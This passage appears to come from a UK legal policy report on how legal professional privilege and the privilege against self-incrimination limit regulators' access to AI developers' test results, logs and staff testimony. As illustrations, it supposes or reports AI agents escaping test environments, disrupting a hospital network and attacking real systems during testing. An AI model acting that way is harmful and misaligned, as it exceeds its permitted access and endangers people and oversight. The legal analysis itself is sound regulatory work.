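Parliament could instead override the privilege openly, which would give testers some evidence of what the developer knew and when. But a developer that expected AISI to read its lawyers' advice would ask for less of it in writing, and its engineers would be slower to tell lawyers about problems. Article 8 of the European Convention also strongly protects lawyers' confidential correspondence, so an override would need much better justification than a demand for test results would.

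### Test reports and incident investigations

Developers often pay outside specialists to red-team a model, which means trying to make it do something dangerous. If nobody expects litigation, the specialists' report is not privileged, even if the developer's lawyers hired them and told them to send it only to the law firm. Legal advice privilege does not cover communications with third parties, including those the lawyers requested. The Court of Appeal decided this in *Wheeler v Le Marchant* (1881), in which solicitors had obtained reports from surveyors before any dispute arose.

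Using the developer's own red team does not solve the problem, because English law does not treat the whole company as the "client". In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Bank of England had set up a small unit to deal with its lawyers about the BCCI inquiry. The Court of Appeal held that only this unit was the client, so legal advice privilege did not cover documents that other employees had written for the lawyers. The court left this narrow view in place in 2018, according to Mondaq's *The Director Of The Serious Fraud Office v Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation*, which describes the client as the people in a company authorised to seek and receive legal advice.

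An engineer who saw a model misbehave will often not be among the employees authorised to seek and receive legal advice on the developer's behalf. A lawyer's notes of an interview with that engineer may therefore fall outside legal advice privilege, as the High Court held of similar notes in the *RBS Rights Issue Litigation* (2016). In *Upjohn v United States* (1981), by contrast, the US Supreme Court protected what employees outside senior management told a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. RBS asked the High Court to apply US law to its interviews, and the court refused. A British court could therefore reject a privilege claim from a San Francisco developer that had followed American practice.

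The position changes once the developer expects to be prosecuted or sued. In December 2010 a whistleblower emailed the mining company ENRC about alleged corruption and fraud (Mansfield, 2018, *Litigation Privilege*). ENRC hired the law firm Dechert and forensic accountants to interview witnesses and gather evidence. According to Tax Journal (2018), ENRC also agreed to give Dechert's findings to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), and handed over those on Kazakhstan but not those on Africa. The SFO then tried to enforce notices for the underlying documents.

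The High Court mostly agreed with the Serious Fraud Office, partly because it thought ENRC had been investigating the facts before it had any real reason to expect a prosecution. In 2018 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on litigation privilege. It held that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution and had investigated mainly to avoid or defend one, so the interview notes and much of the accountants' work were privileged. ENRC's promises of cooperation did not change this, because it had never agreed to hand over those documents. Testers who rely on a developer's promise to be open about an incident would therefore be safer with a written commitment that lists what the developer will provide.

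If an AI agent shut down part of a hospital's network, privilege under *ENRC* could protect the notes of a law firm preparing for the hospital's claim, but not the agent's logs, which existed before the lawyers were involved. The engineers' review, written that weekend to stop the agent doing it again, would probably be unprotected too. It is closer to the report in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980) than to the documents protected in *ENRC*. After a railwayman died in a collision, the board wrote that report both to learn how to prevent another accident and to help its solicitor with the expected claim. The board headed the report as being for its solicitor, but the House of Lords ordered the board to disclose it because preparing for litigation had not been its dominant purpose.

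### Release memos and lawyers with two jobs

Many important documents go to lawyers and other staff together. *Civil Aviation Authority v Jet2.com* (2020) arose after the aviation regulator issued a press release criticising the airline Jet2 for not joining a scheme for resolving passengers' complaints. Jet2 asked to see internal drafts of a letter the regulator had sent it. Staff had sent a draft to in-house lawyers and other colleagues in the same email.

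The Court of Appeal held that legal advice privilege applies to a communication only if legal advice is its dominant purpose. Lord Justice Hickinbottom conceded that earlier cases "do not speak with a single, clear voice", according to Legal Futures' *Legal advice must be “dominant purpose” for privilege to apply*. Littleton Chambers' *Important new Court of Appeal decision on legal advice privilege* says that copying in a lawyer does not make an email privileged if the sender mainly wanted colleagues' commercial views. The trial judge had gone further and treated one email as two, so the copy sent to the lawyer could be privileged while the copy sent to a colleague for commercial comment was not, as Hogan Lovells' *Multi-addressee communications* explains.

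For example, a developer's head of testing might send the chief executive a memo that recommends a launch and summarises the safety results, with a copy to the general counsel (the company's senior in-house lawyer). The memo's main purpose is to help the company decide whether to launch, so testers can have it. If the general counsel replies that the launch might breach a contract, the reply is privileged. If someone then adds that warning to the memo as a new paragraph, the developer can black out the paragraph but must disclose the rest.

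English law gives in-house lawyers the same privilege as outside ones. But many in-house lawyers also do non-legal work, and the law firm Lewis Silkin thought the *Jet2* ruling particularly important for those in mixed roles. At an AI developer, the general counsel may sit on the committee that approves releases, or run the policy team. When that person votes to delay a launch because the model answers questions about viruses too well, the reason is safety, not law. Hickinbottom said that people who want the privilege should "take proper care". The law firm White & Case cites those words as a reason to consider an email's purpose as soon as an in-house lawyer becomes involved.

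Advice from American lawyers is privileged in Britain too. The UK Supreme Court treated foreign lawyers as members of the legal profession for this purpose, and in *PJSC Tatneft v Bogolyubov* (2020) the High Court applied that approach to a foreign company's in-house lawyers. Sharing advice voluntarily carries an extra risk for a US developer. English courts let a client show a document to one body for a limited purpose and keep the privilege against everyone else, but most US federal appeal courts do not. If the developer volunteers its lawyers' report to AISI, people suing the developer in California may be able to demand it too.

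### Whether lawyers could hide test results

A developer that has lawyers order every safety test, attend every meeting and mark every page "privileged" should in most cases still fail to conceal a bad result, though it would cause testers some trouble. The label does not prove that a document is privileged. The dominant purpose of a test before release is normally to find out whether the model is safe enough to sell, and the developer would have run the test without any lawyers involved.

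Frontier developers have an unusual advantage because they face so many lawsuits, over copyright and over harm to users, that they can nearly always point to litigation they expect. But that satisfies only one part of the test, and the developer must also show that the particular document was made mainly for that litigation. A routine evaluation of a model's hacking ability, for example, has little to do with a copyright claim.

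A developer claiming litigation privilege has to prove the purpose of the work. After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, the oil company Total claimed this privilege for its accident investigation. In *West London Pipeline v Total* (2008), the High Court found Total's evidence about the investigation's purpose inadequate and told it to provide more. The court treated reading the documents itself as a last resort. Testers challenging a claim should therefore ask who ordered the work, what instructions that person gave, and whether company policy would have required the test anyway.

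Privilege also protects communications rather than facts. An engineer may refuse to repeat what the company's lawyer said, but cannot rely on privilege to avoid describing what the model did. A developer asked in a notice whether Model M has ever escaped a test environment has to answer from its own knowledge, even if it has discussed the escape only with lawyers. The position is less clear if the developer learned of the escape only from a privileged investigation. Testers can often avoid that question by demanding the logs and working out what happened themselves, or by running the model again.

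Under the iniquity exception, privilege does not protect communications made to further a crime or fraud. Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal finds that privilege affords protection against regulators requests* lists this and statutory override as the two exceptions that remained after *Sports Direct*. Under *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024), anyone relying on the iniquity exception must normally show that the wrongdoing more likely than not happened. A developer that asks its lawyer whether it broke the law by failing to report an incident keeps its privilege, even if the answer is yes. But if it uses the lawyer to help prepare a false answer to a notice, it loses privilege for those communications, whether or not the lawyer knew the answer was false. The exception will rarely help testers at the start of an investigation, because they need evidence of the wrongdoing before they can see the documents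 that would prove it.

The better remedy is a duty to keep safety records. Legislation could require a developer to record the version, date, instructions and score of every test for certain dangerous capabilities, and to produce those records on request. A record made because the law requires it is not made mainly for legal advice, so a lawyer's involvement would not make it privileged. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill similarly requires regulated companies to notify a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Lawyers could still write their own confidential analysis of the same events.

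Such a duty cannot produce records of tests that nobody ran, and a developer worried about its records might test less. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring every developer to run certain tests. Even then, testers would not see the candid assessments that often appear only in messages to lawyers, such as an engineer's estimate of how likely a failure is to happen again.

They could also lose time. The FRC served its notice on Sports Direct on 20 April 2017, and the Court of Appeal ruled 34 months later, on 18 February 2020. A developer that withheld a report for that long would probably have replaced the model several times before it had to hand the report over.

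### Material typed into AI tools

Developers' staff constantly use chatbots, including for legal questions. An engineer who asks a chatbot whether an incident is reportable is not consulting a lawyer, so the answer is not legal advice for the purposes of privilege. Spencer West's *Paste, Wait, Waive* says that anyone claiming otherwise must first address *Prudential*. The position might be different if a lawyer had told the engineer to use the chatbot to prepare for a legal meeting, or if the engineer was drafting a question for the lawyer with it, but no British court has settled this.

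Anyone who pastes a lawyer's advice into a chatbot also risks losing privilege in it. In *Munir v Home Secretary* (2026), three judges of the Upper Tribunal dealt with two immigration cases in which legal representatives had cited court decisions invented by AI. The judges added that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on the effect of putting privileged material into AI tools. Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege* points out that such a waiver is permanent.

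The remark is weaker authority than it sounds, because it did not decide the case, as DAC Beachcroft notes, and higher courts are free to disagree. It is also technically imprecise, since ChatGPT is not open source and text typed into it is not published on the internet. The tribunal seems to have meant tools open to the public, because it contrasted them with "closed" ones. The Law Gazette gives a company's private version of Microsoft Copilot as an example of a closed tool. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, interprets the distinction as being between tools that retain and use what people upload and tools that do not.

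Goodwin's version could matter to a frontier developer whose staff use its own models. If the general counsel summarises a legal opinion with an internal model, and nobody outside the company can see the text, the opinion should remain confidential. If the company then trains its next public model on staff conversations, testers could argue that it has treated the opinion as ordinary data. They would still struggle to show that anyone outside the company could recover it.

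User records raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Law firms and their clients use commercial chatbots, so a notice for a million conversations would almost certainly capture legal advice belonging to people who do not know about the notice. The developer cannot waive their privilege. Under *Munir*, people using the free public version may already have lost privilege, but AISI would be unwise to base a procedure on that untested remark. AISI could exclude business accounts, where most of this material is likely to be, and screen the remaining conversations before any tester reads them.

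### Sifting documents before testers read them

A developer answering a notice does the first sift for privileged material itself, by searching for its lawyers' names and email addresses and for words such as "privileged" and "legal advice". The search returns too much, including every release memo copied to the general counsel, and it misses advice that an executive has forwarded without naming its source. A lawyer then has to read what the search found and check a sample of the rest. The developer could use an AI model for the first pass if the model runs on a closed system and the lawyer checks its work.

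The developer should then give testers a list of what it has withheld, with enough detail for them to challenge a claim but without revealing the advice. The notice can specify the form. Three entries might look like this:

| Date | From and to | Description | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | General counsel to chief executive | Email on duties to report a test result | Legal advice |
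| 4 March | Head of testing to release committee, copied to general counsel | Release memo, provided with paragraph 6 blacked out | Paragraph 6 repeats legal advice |
| 9 March | Law firm to forensic expert | Instructions for a report on the hospital incident | Litigation: hospital threatened a claim on 2 March |

From the second entry, testers can see that the memo exists and that they have nearly all of it. The third gives the date of the threat because the privilege claim depends on whether anybody expected litigation when the law firm wrote to the expert. Testers could not tell this from an entry that read only "privileged report".

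If the two sides disagree about an item, they can send it to an independent barrister who has no part in the testing. The developer should send it on written terms that preserve its privilege, and the testers should not see the item until the barrister has decided. The barrister's view is binding only if both sides agree that it should be, and a court can still rule on the claim to privilege. Meanwhile, the developer should hand over everything not in dispute, and testing should continue.

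Inspectors who copy or seize a whole device have a harder task, because they take the material before anyone has sorted it. In *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016), the Serious Fraud Office's own technical staff used search terms to separate material that might be privileged on devices obtained from a suspect, then sent it to an independent lawyer. McKenzie argued that only outsiders should run the search. The High Court disagreed, because the technical staff were not part of the investigation team and the system could reasonably be expected to keep privileged material from that team. AISI could therefore use its own engineers to sift a seized server, provided they were not also testing the model.

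Officials need statutory authority to take a device away for sifting. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 gives this authority to officials who have one of the search powers listed in the Act. They must return privileged items unless they cannot reasonably separate these from material they may keep. If ministers want AI inspectors to be able to take devices away, they should make sure the new inspection power is on the list. Otherwise, inspectors might have to sort the files on the developer's premises.

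The developer also needs someone who can rule on its objections. In *Vinci Construction and GTM Génie Civil v France* (2015), French competition investigators seized large numbers of files and whole email accounts from two construction companies, including correspondence with their lawyers. The companies could not check or discuss the documents during the search. A French judge later confirmed that the investigators had followed the procedure, but did not examine the documents that the companies said were privileged. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. It held that a judge faced with a specific claim of privilege must examine the documents and order their return if the claim is right.

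Live access to a model carries the same risk to a lesser degree. A developer's internal assistant may be able to search company files, including the legal department's, so a tester could unintentionally retrieve a lawyer's opinion. The notice should specify a version without access to those files, unless AISI wants to test that access.

Some privileged material will still reach testers. In civil litigation, a party that receives a privileged document by mistake needs the court's permission to use it, and courts usually refuse if the mistake was obvious. That rule does not govern what a regulator receives under a notice. The developer could ask for an injunction to keep the material confidential, but it would have to act quickly, and the outcome is uncertain if prosecutors already have the document. A notice can require any tester who opens an apparently privileged file to stop reading, lock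 the file and tell the developer the same day. If the privilege claim is valid, AISI should delete its copies and record who read the file. A tester who has read the developer's strategy for resisting a penalty should take no further part in deciding whether to impose one.

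## Self-incrimination: when a developer or its staff may refuse to answer

An inspector might ask an engineer whether she switched off the monitoring before an AI agent broke into a hospital's network. If she has never spoken to a lawyer, legal professional privilege does not help her, but she may be able to refuse to answer under the privilege against self-incrimination, because a truthful answer could help to convict her. This privilege is much weaker than legal professional privilege. Courts readily find that a statute has removed it even when the statute does not mention it. It also mostly does not cover things that already exist, such as a model, its logs and its test results, so testers are more likely to be refused explanations than data.

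### A real risk of prosecution

The usual test comes from *Blunt v Park Lane Hotel Ltd* (1942), where Lord Justice Goddard said that people may refuse to answer a question if the judge thinks the answer would tend to expose them to a criminal charge or penalty that is "reasonably likely" to follow. A woman suing a hotel for slander did not want to say whether she had committed adultery, because church courts could in theory punish it. The Court of Appeal made her answer because no church court was likely to punish her. The judge has to consider each question separately, so an engineer cannot refuse a whole interview because one subject might incriminate them.

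A witness also cannot claim the privilege unless answering would materially increase the risk of incrimination, according to a ruling in a murder case reported by LH Chambers, a group of barristers. If the logs show that an engineer switched off the monitoring, and she has already admitted it in an email, she would struggle to refuse to confirm it.

The UK Supreme Court took this reasoning further in *Beghal v DPP* (2015). Police had stopped Sylvie Beghal at an airport under a terrorism law that requires travellers to answer questions, and she refused to answer most of them. The court held that she faced no "real and appreciable" risk, because a trial judge would inevitably exclude answers that the law had forced her to give. On this reasoning, a person has a weaker case for refusing to answer when the law gives the answer more protection afterwards.

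### Companies and their employees

English law lets a company claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye Safety Glass* (1939), Triplex sued Lancegaye for libel, which was then a crime as well as a civil wrong. Lancegaye did not want to answer written questions that might expose it to prosecution. The Court of Appeal held that a company could rely on the privilege because a conviction can badly damage its reputation and its members, even though it cannot be imprisoned.

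Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination under the US Constitution, and Australia's highest court refused it to them in 1993. An American developer may therefore have a right in England that it lacks at home. The main objection to giving companies the privilege is that it protects human beings from pressure to confess, which a company cannot feel.

It is less clear that companies have the same right under Article 6 of the European Convention. In *Volaw Trust and Corporate Services Ltd* (2019), the Jersey authorities conceded the point, so the Privy Council, Jersey's final court of appeal, did not have to decide it.

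A company and its employees can each claim the privilege against self-incrimination only for themselves. After an incident, a developer could not refuse to answer because the answer would incriminate its head of testing, and she could not refuse because her answer would incriminate the developer. She would need her own lawyer because their interests may conflict. For example, the developer might want to give a full account that blames her, and she could not use her privilege to stop it.

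A company can answer a notice only through people. In *Volaw*, the Privy Council rejected the directors' argument that notices sent to their company also forced them to incriminate themselves. It reasoned that the notices were not addressed to the directors, the documents belonged to the company, and other staff could produce them. That reasoning fits stored test results well, but it fits less well if only one engineer understands why a model failed and the developer tells her to write the explanation.

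### Fear of prosecution abroad

People cannot refuse to answer because they fear prosecution or penalties under foreign law. In civil proceedings, section 14 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968 limits the privilege against self-incrimination to offences and penalties under the law of any part of the UK. The section also lets people refuse if the answer would incriminate their spouse or civil partner. In *Brannigan v Davison* (1997), a New Zealand case, the Privy Council held that the common law privilege does not cover foreign law either. Lord Nicholls reasoned that otherwise another country's decision about what to punish would determine what a domestic court could find out.

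Brexit has made this limit more important for AI developers. In *Rio Tinto Zinc v Westinghouse* (1978), a mining company resisted producing documents for American litigation because they might expose it to a European Commission fine for taking part in a cartel. The House of Lords allowed it to refuse because European competition rules were then part of UK law. The EU's AI Act, under which developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, is not part of UK law. Fear of such a fine, or of a penalty under California's frontier AI law, would therefore not entitle a developer to refuse to answer AISI. The developer might still argue that the risk made the demand disproportionate or, if the legislation allows one, gave it a reasonable excuse for not answering.

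Article 6 could give slightly more protection. In *Volaw*, the Privy Council doubted that there was a simple answer for foreign trials, and suggested the test might be whether the person risked a flagrant denial of justice. It did not have to decide, because any trial would have been in Norway or Jersey, where the Convention applies. The US is not a party, but it would be hard to call an ordinary American trial a flagrant denial of justice.

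US law gives some protection to engineers who are forced to answer a UK authority's questions. In *United States v Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out the convictions of two British former bankers because the main witness had read answers that the UK's financial regulator had forced them to give. Their employer, as a company, could not have claimed this constitutional protection against self-incrimination. A US developer's lawyers may therefore worry more about the company's written answers than about its engineers' interviews.

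### Removal by implication

An Act can remove the privilege expressly. Section 13 of the Fraud Act 2006, for example, requires people to answer questions in property cases even if their answers incriminate them in fraud, but prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them in a fraud trial. Many older powers do not mention the privilege, so courts have to infer what Parliament intended.

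In 1995, Hertfordshire County Council found more than 100 tonnes of clinical waste at two sites that had no licence for it. The council served a notice on Green Environmental Industries, the company occupying the sites, asking among other things which companies and hospitals had supplied the waste. Green asked for an assurance that the council would not use its answers in a prosecution. The council refused but still insisted on the answers, according to Estates Gazette's *R v Hertfordshire County Council, ex parte Green Environmental Industries Ltd*.

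The House of Lords ruled for the council in 2000. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Lords reasoned that the council's power existed to protect public health and that officials often needed the information urgently. The power would fail if those who knew most about a hazard could refuse to describe it. Green had to answer, but could ask a trial judge to exclude the answers if the council prosecuted.

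Courts have applied similar reasoning to other investigators. In *In Re London United Investments Plc* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that people could not use the privilege to refuse questions from government-appointed company inspectors. In *Beghal*, the Supreme Court held that the airport power also removed the privilege because, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the power would otherwise have been largely useless.

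The purpose of each power explains why these rulings differ from *Morgan Grenfell*, in which the House of Lords refused to infer that a power to demand documents overrode legal professional privilege. An investigator can learn how waste reached a warehouse without reading legal advice, but often not without questioning whoever put it there.

A power to investigate AI incidents would resemble the one in *Green*. If an agent had shut down part of a hospital's network, inspectors would need to know quickly whether other hospitals were using the same version, and the developer might be the only one who could tell them. A power to test models before release is less similar because most developers whose models AISI tests have committed no crime, so the testing would still work if a few people occasionally refused to answer. A court could reasonably find that only the incident power removed the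 privilege.

Lord Hughes said in *Beghal* that once someone is "charged" in the Convention sense, Article 6 confers its own privilege against self-incrimination, so even a clear removal of the common-law privilege is ineffective. This can happen before any formal charge, if an allegation has substantially affected the person's position and made them in effect a suspect. An inspector who begins to suspect an engineer of a crime should therefore stop compelling answers and take legal advice.

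Drafters can avoid most of the uncertainty by stating in the legislation whether the privilege against self-incrimination applies. The Data Protection Act 2018 keeps the privilege for information notices, except for offences under the Act itself. An AI power could do the same, or it could require every answer and restrict how those answers are later used.

### Compelled answers and pre-existing material

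The leading case on compelled answers is *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), which arose from the drinks company Guinness's takeover of Distillers in 1986. Government inspectors investigated an unlawful scheme to support Guinness's share price and questioned Guinness's chief executive, Ernest Saunders, who faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors later read his answers to the jury that convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers had made the trial unfair. Some of the answers were denials, but the prosecution had used them to attack his honesty. The court did not object to the questioning itself, because the inspectors were investigating the company's affairs and Saunders had not yet been charged.

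The court added that the privilege does not extend to material with "an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as documents taken under a warrant, samples of breath, blood and urine, and tissue for DNA tests. Compulsion does not change the contents of such material, though it can change what a frightened person says.

English judges at first treated this as a firm rule. In *C plc v P* (2007), a company suing P had obtained a court order to search his premises. P let the search go ahead but said he would rely on the privilege if necessary. The search revealed indecent images of children on his computer. The Court of Appeal held that the police could have the images because the privilege did not cover "real" and "independent" evidence.

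The rule is hard to apply to encryption keys. Police suspected two men, S and A, of helping someone under terrorism restrictions to move to a secret address, and found encrypted files on their computers. The men refused to disclose the keys, which was itself an offence. In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer. The key is not incriminating in itself, and both it and the contents exist independently of the suspect. But knowing the key could be incriminating, because it might show that the suspect controlled the files.

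The court held that the privilege might cover the men's knowledge of the keys, but only if the files were incriminating. It also held that any interference with the privilege was proportionate, because a judge had to approve the notices, the police already held the files lawfully, and the trial judge could exclude evidence that the men had known the keys.

In *Volaw*, the Privy Council said it was too categorical to claim that Article 6 never protects existing documents. Norway was investigating companies connected with a businessman, Berge Gerdt Larsen, whose affairs Volaw administered in Jersey. Jersey's tax authority issued notices requiring Volaw to produce all its records on him and the companies, going back to 1998. The Privy Council considered the kind and degree of compulsion, the public interest in investigating the offence, the procedural safeguards, and the use that prosecutors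 might make of the material. It upheld the notices because Volaw faced only a possible fine, the suspected tax offences were serious, and the companies could object at any later trial.

In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights put more weight on what officials know beforehand. Dutch tax officials had information showing that Levinus de Legé held an account at a Luxembourg bank. A judge ordered him to produce his statements or pay €5,000 a day, up to €50,000. He complied, and the officials used the statements to recalculate his tax fine. The court unanimously found no violation. It held that the privilege did not cover the use of the statements, because officials had demanded specific, relevant, pre-existing documents that they knew about. The court distinguished this from a "fishing expedition", in which officials force a person to supply documents they believe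 must exist, without being certain.

Escobar Veas (2023) compares the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in *De Legé v. the Netherlands* with that of the US Supreme Court. In the US, producing a document can count as testimony if the government learns from it that the document exists, but not if the government already knew. American lawyers will therefore find *De Legé* familiar, although companies cannot claim this protection in the US.

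The cases agree that forcing a suspect to answer questions engages the privilege, and that officials can normally obtain a specific existing item they know about. They differ on broader demands. Under *C plc v P*, it does not matter whether officials knew that the material existed. *De Legé* makes their knowledge central in financial cases, and the court has not said whether the same test applies outside them. In *Volaw*, the public interest in the investigation counted in favour of the notices, but it is not among the factors listed in *De Legé*.

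The European Court of Human Rights might now be less willing to accept a demand as broad as the one in *Volaw*, especially if the authorities had punished the company for refusing. The Privy Council noted that nobody had prosecuted Volaw for refusing. It contrasted this with *Funke v France* (1993), in which the European Court found a violation after French courts fined a man who would not produce foreign bank statements.

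Section 14 covers producing "any document or thing" as well as answering questions. In *C plc v P*, other people found the images during a search, whereas a notice would require the developer to find and hand over the evidence, as in *Rio Tinto*. A developer could therefore argue that the common law protects some documents that Article 6 does not. An English High Court judge would normally have to follow *C plc v P*, but might accept that it does not apply because of this difference.

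### Applying the line to a frontier model

The table assumes that the legislation has not removed the privilege and that the developer faces a real risk of prosecution in the UK.

| What the notice demands | Could the developer or engineer refuse? | What testers could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Very unlikely | Queries through the developer's servers |
| Stored results of a named test | Unlikely, if AISI knows the results exist | Published results, or a new test |
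| A fresh test | Unsettled | Tests on the version already on sale |
| A written explanation of a known failure | Yes | Logs, repeated tests and earlier incident reviews |
| An engineer's interview | The engineer could, question by question | Other witnesses and messages from the time |

The weights are the easiest item to compel. They existed before the notice, everyone knows that the developer has them, and producing them reveals nothing about what anyone thought or intended. If AISI already lawfully held an encrypted copy, *R v S and A* suggests that the developer would have to provide the key. Showing that it knows the key would reveal nothing new, because nobody doubts that the developer controls its own model.

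Whether a developer can refuse to hand over stored evaluation results depends more on the wording of the notice. Developers often name the tests they ran in their published safety reports, so AISI can ask for "the full results of the hacking test described on page 40". A notice for "all results showing that the model is dangerous" invites the objection about fishing and makes the developer decide which results show danger. If AISI first asked for a list of every test, the list would be a new answer produced under compulsion. Routine records that the law requires developers to keep would avoid this problem, because AISI would know they ought to exist and could describe them exactly.

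No British court has decided how the privilege applies to a fresh test of an AI model. The model's output is probably closer to a breath sample than to a confession, since it depends on the weights and the question rather than on what an engineer chooses to say. *Saunders* puts breath samples outside the privilege, even though they do not exist before the test. The same reasoning could cover the model's results, which are not pre-existing documents because they would not exist without the notice.

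AISI would have the strongest case if its own testers ran the test and collected the raw output. If the developer's staff chose the settings, interpreted the failures and wrote a report, the report would contain their knowledge and judgement, and a court could treat those parts as compelled answers. *De Legé* also refers to documents created "for the purpose of the criminal proceedings", so AISI should record that it wants the test for safety reasons.

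A written explanation of a known failure is a compelled answer, but testers can reduce the risk of self-incrimination by asking for facts. Estates Gazette reports that the House of Lords upheld the questions in *Green* partly because none of them invited an admission of wrongdoing. A tester could likewise ask, "Which version was running at 2 a.m., and which other customers have it?", but "Why did you release a version that you knew was unsafe?" would invite an admission. Factual answers can still help a prosecutor, as Saunders's denials did, but inspectors can usually protect other hospitals without knowing who was to blame.

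Inspectors lose most when an engineer refuses to be interviewed. Logs can show that she switched off the monitoring at 1.40 a.m., but not whether she misunderstood a warning, followed an instruction or wanted to finish a test quickly. Those explanations need different remedies, and inspectors could not find out which was right by repeating the test.

### Offences a developer could face

Building a model that could help someone carry out a cyber attack is not generally a crime in the UK. The closest offence, under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is supplying a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. An internal email predicting that criminals would use a model for hacking could help to prove that belief. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that selling access to a general-purpose model counts as supplying a hacking tool, though publishing its weights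 looks more like supply.

The same Act covers unauthorised access to computers. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the access was unauthorised, but the main offences require a person to know that the access is unauthorised. An unexpected escape would rarely meet this requirement. An engineer who noticed the escape and let the agent continue would be at greater legal risk, and an inspector would naturally ask when she noticed. AISI's own staff could face the same question, because they were running the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people.

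An executive who knowingly makes false safety claims to win customers or investors may be committing fraud. Since September 2025, a large company can also be guilty of an offence if it fails to prevent an employee from committing fraud meant to benefit the company, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. An engineer's account of what the executive knew could therefore help convict both the executive and the company.

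If someone died after an AI agent disrupted a hospital, prosecutors might consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care. Health and safety offences require less proof of fault, because an employer must protect the public from the risks of its work as far as is reasonably practicable. It is uncertain how far that duty applies to a foreign company whose model a British hospital uses.

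Training data, as well as safety testing, can create a risk of self-incrimination. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that a public dataset used to train image generators included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is an offence in the UK, subject to narrow defences, so a developer that found them in its data would have reason to worry about receiving a notice to disclose what it had collected.

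### Whether the privilege matters without criminal AI duties

The privilege against self-incrimination generally matters little for ordinary capability tests while developers face no criminal penalty for breaching an AI safety duty. An engineer who tells AISI that Model M can break into a test network, or that it performs worse with its filters on, has normally admitted nothing that a prosecutor could use.

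The argument leaves out civil penalties. Section 14 covers proceedings for a "penalty" as well as for an offence, and the fines that Rio Tinto feared were not criminal convictions. A regulatory fine can also count as criminal under Article 6. In *De Legé*, the European Court treated a tax fine of less than €1,000 as criminal, although it accepted that the safeguards need not apply as strictly to tax fines as to serious crimes. If ministers set large penalties under the AI agent clause, the privilege against self-incrimination could still apply even if those penalties were called civil.

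Following *Green*, a court would probably find that a power to question developers about breaches removed the common-law privilege against self-incrimination for penalties under the same regulations. That finding would not cover older offences. Whatever the AI regulations provide, a person answering questions about a hospital incident would still have to consider computer misuse, fraud and manslaughter.

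The privilege therefore matters most after a serious incident, when testers most need to know what the developer's staff saw and did, and least before release. Even a weak claim can delay testers. If an engineer's lawyer objects to 12 of 40 questions, a judge may have to consider all 12 while the hospital waits to hear whether it can safely switch the agent back on.

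## Limiting how compelled answers may be used afterwards

A use restriction lets Parliament require an engineer to explain why she switched off an AI agent's monitoring, while stopping prosecutors from using her explanation to convict her. Inspectors learn her reasons, which they could not get from logs, and prosecutors have to prove their case with other evidence.

A use restriction gives much less protection than immunity. Prosecutors can still charge the engineer over the monitoring if they have logs, messages or colleagues' evidence. The restriction also covers only answers that the law required, not what she volunteers. Since AISI tests by agreement, an engineer who talks frankly to its testers today has less protection than she would have under a notice with a use restriction. Her lawyer might therefore ask for a notice even if she is willing to talk.

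### The Serious Fraud Office model

Under section 2 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) can require anyone with relevant information, including a suspect, to answer questions. A person can be imprisoned for up to six months for refusing without a reasonable excuse, two years for giving a false answer, and seven years for destroying relevant documents.

Subsection (8) lets prosecutors use a person's statement against them in only two situations. One is a prosecution for knowingly or recklessly misleading the SFO. The other is a prosecution for a different offence, if the person gives evidence that contradicts the statement.

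Parliament narrowed the second exception through section 59 and Schedule 3 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Since April 2000, the exception has applied only if the defence also raises the statement at the trial. For example, if an engineer tells investigators that she switched off the monitoring, then tells the jury at her trial that it was running all night, the prosecutor can confront her with her earlier answer only if she or her barrister brings it up first. Before the change, the prosecutor could have done so without waiting for the defence to raise it.

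Subsection (8) protects whoever made the statement, including a company. The statement "may only be used in evidence against him" in the two kinds of prosecution, so the subsection, read literally, also keeps it out of civil cases against that person. The *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* is clearer about its scope. It restricts the use of answers to disclosure notices in "any criminal proceedings", with exceptions for false statements, and does not mention civil proceedings.

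### Companies, bankrupts and banks

Schedule 3 also amended Acts on companies, insolvency and financial services, because the European Court had ruled in *Saunders* that it was unfair to use Saunders's compelled answers at his trial. As Wells explains in *Right to silence*, the 1999 Act kept the powers to question people and restricted only how prosecutors could use the answers.

The Insolvency Act 1986 uses the usual formula, under which the prosecution may not introduce evidence "relating to" a compelled statement or ask questions about it unless the defendant does so first. The defendant loses this protection by raising the statement at all, even without contradicting it. The Act also excludes a list of offences from the protection, including a bankrupt's failure to disclose property. Copying this approach for AI could protect very little, because each excluded offence gives an engineer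 another reason to say as little as possible.

The formula protects statements but not documents. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 7 of 2000)* (2001), the law had compelled a bankrupt to hand over his papers, and prosecutors wanted to use them to show that gambling had contributed to his bankruptcy. The Court of Appeal held that using them would not breach his right to a fair trial, because they did not contain statements he had made under compulsion. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's logs.

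Section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 has a similar rule for statements made to financial investigators, with exceptions for offences of making false statements. It also bars the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from using a person's statement to fine that person for market abuse, such as insider dealing. The government added this protection while the bill was before Parliament, after lawyers warned that the European Court might treat those fines as criminal.

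The protection does not extend to other fines, so the FCA can use a banker's compelled interview to fine the banker for ordinary misconduct. Section 174 also covers only statements to appointed investigators, not written answers to the FCA's general information notices, which most resemble the notices AISI might serve on a developer.

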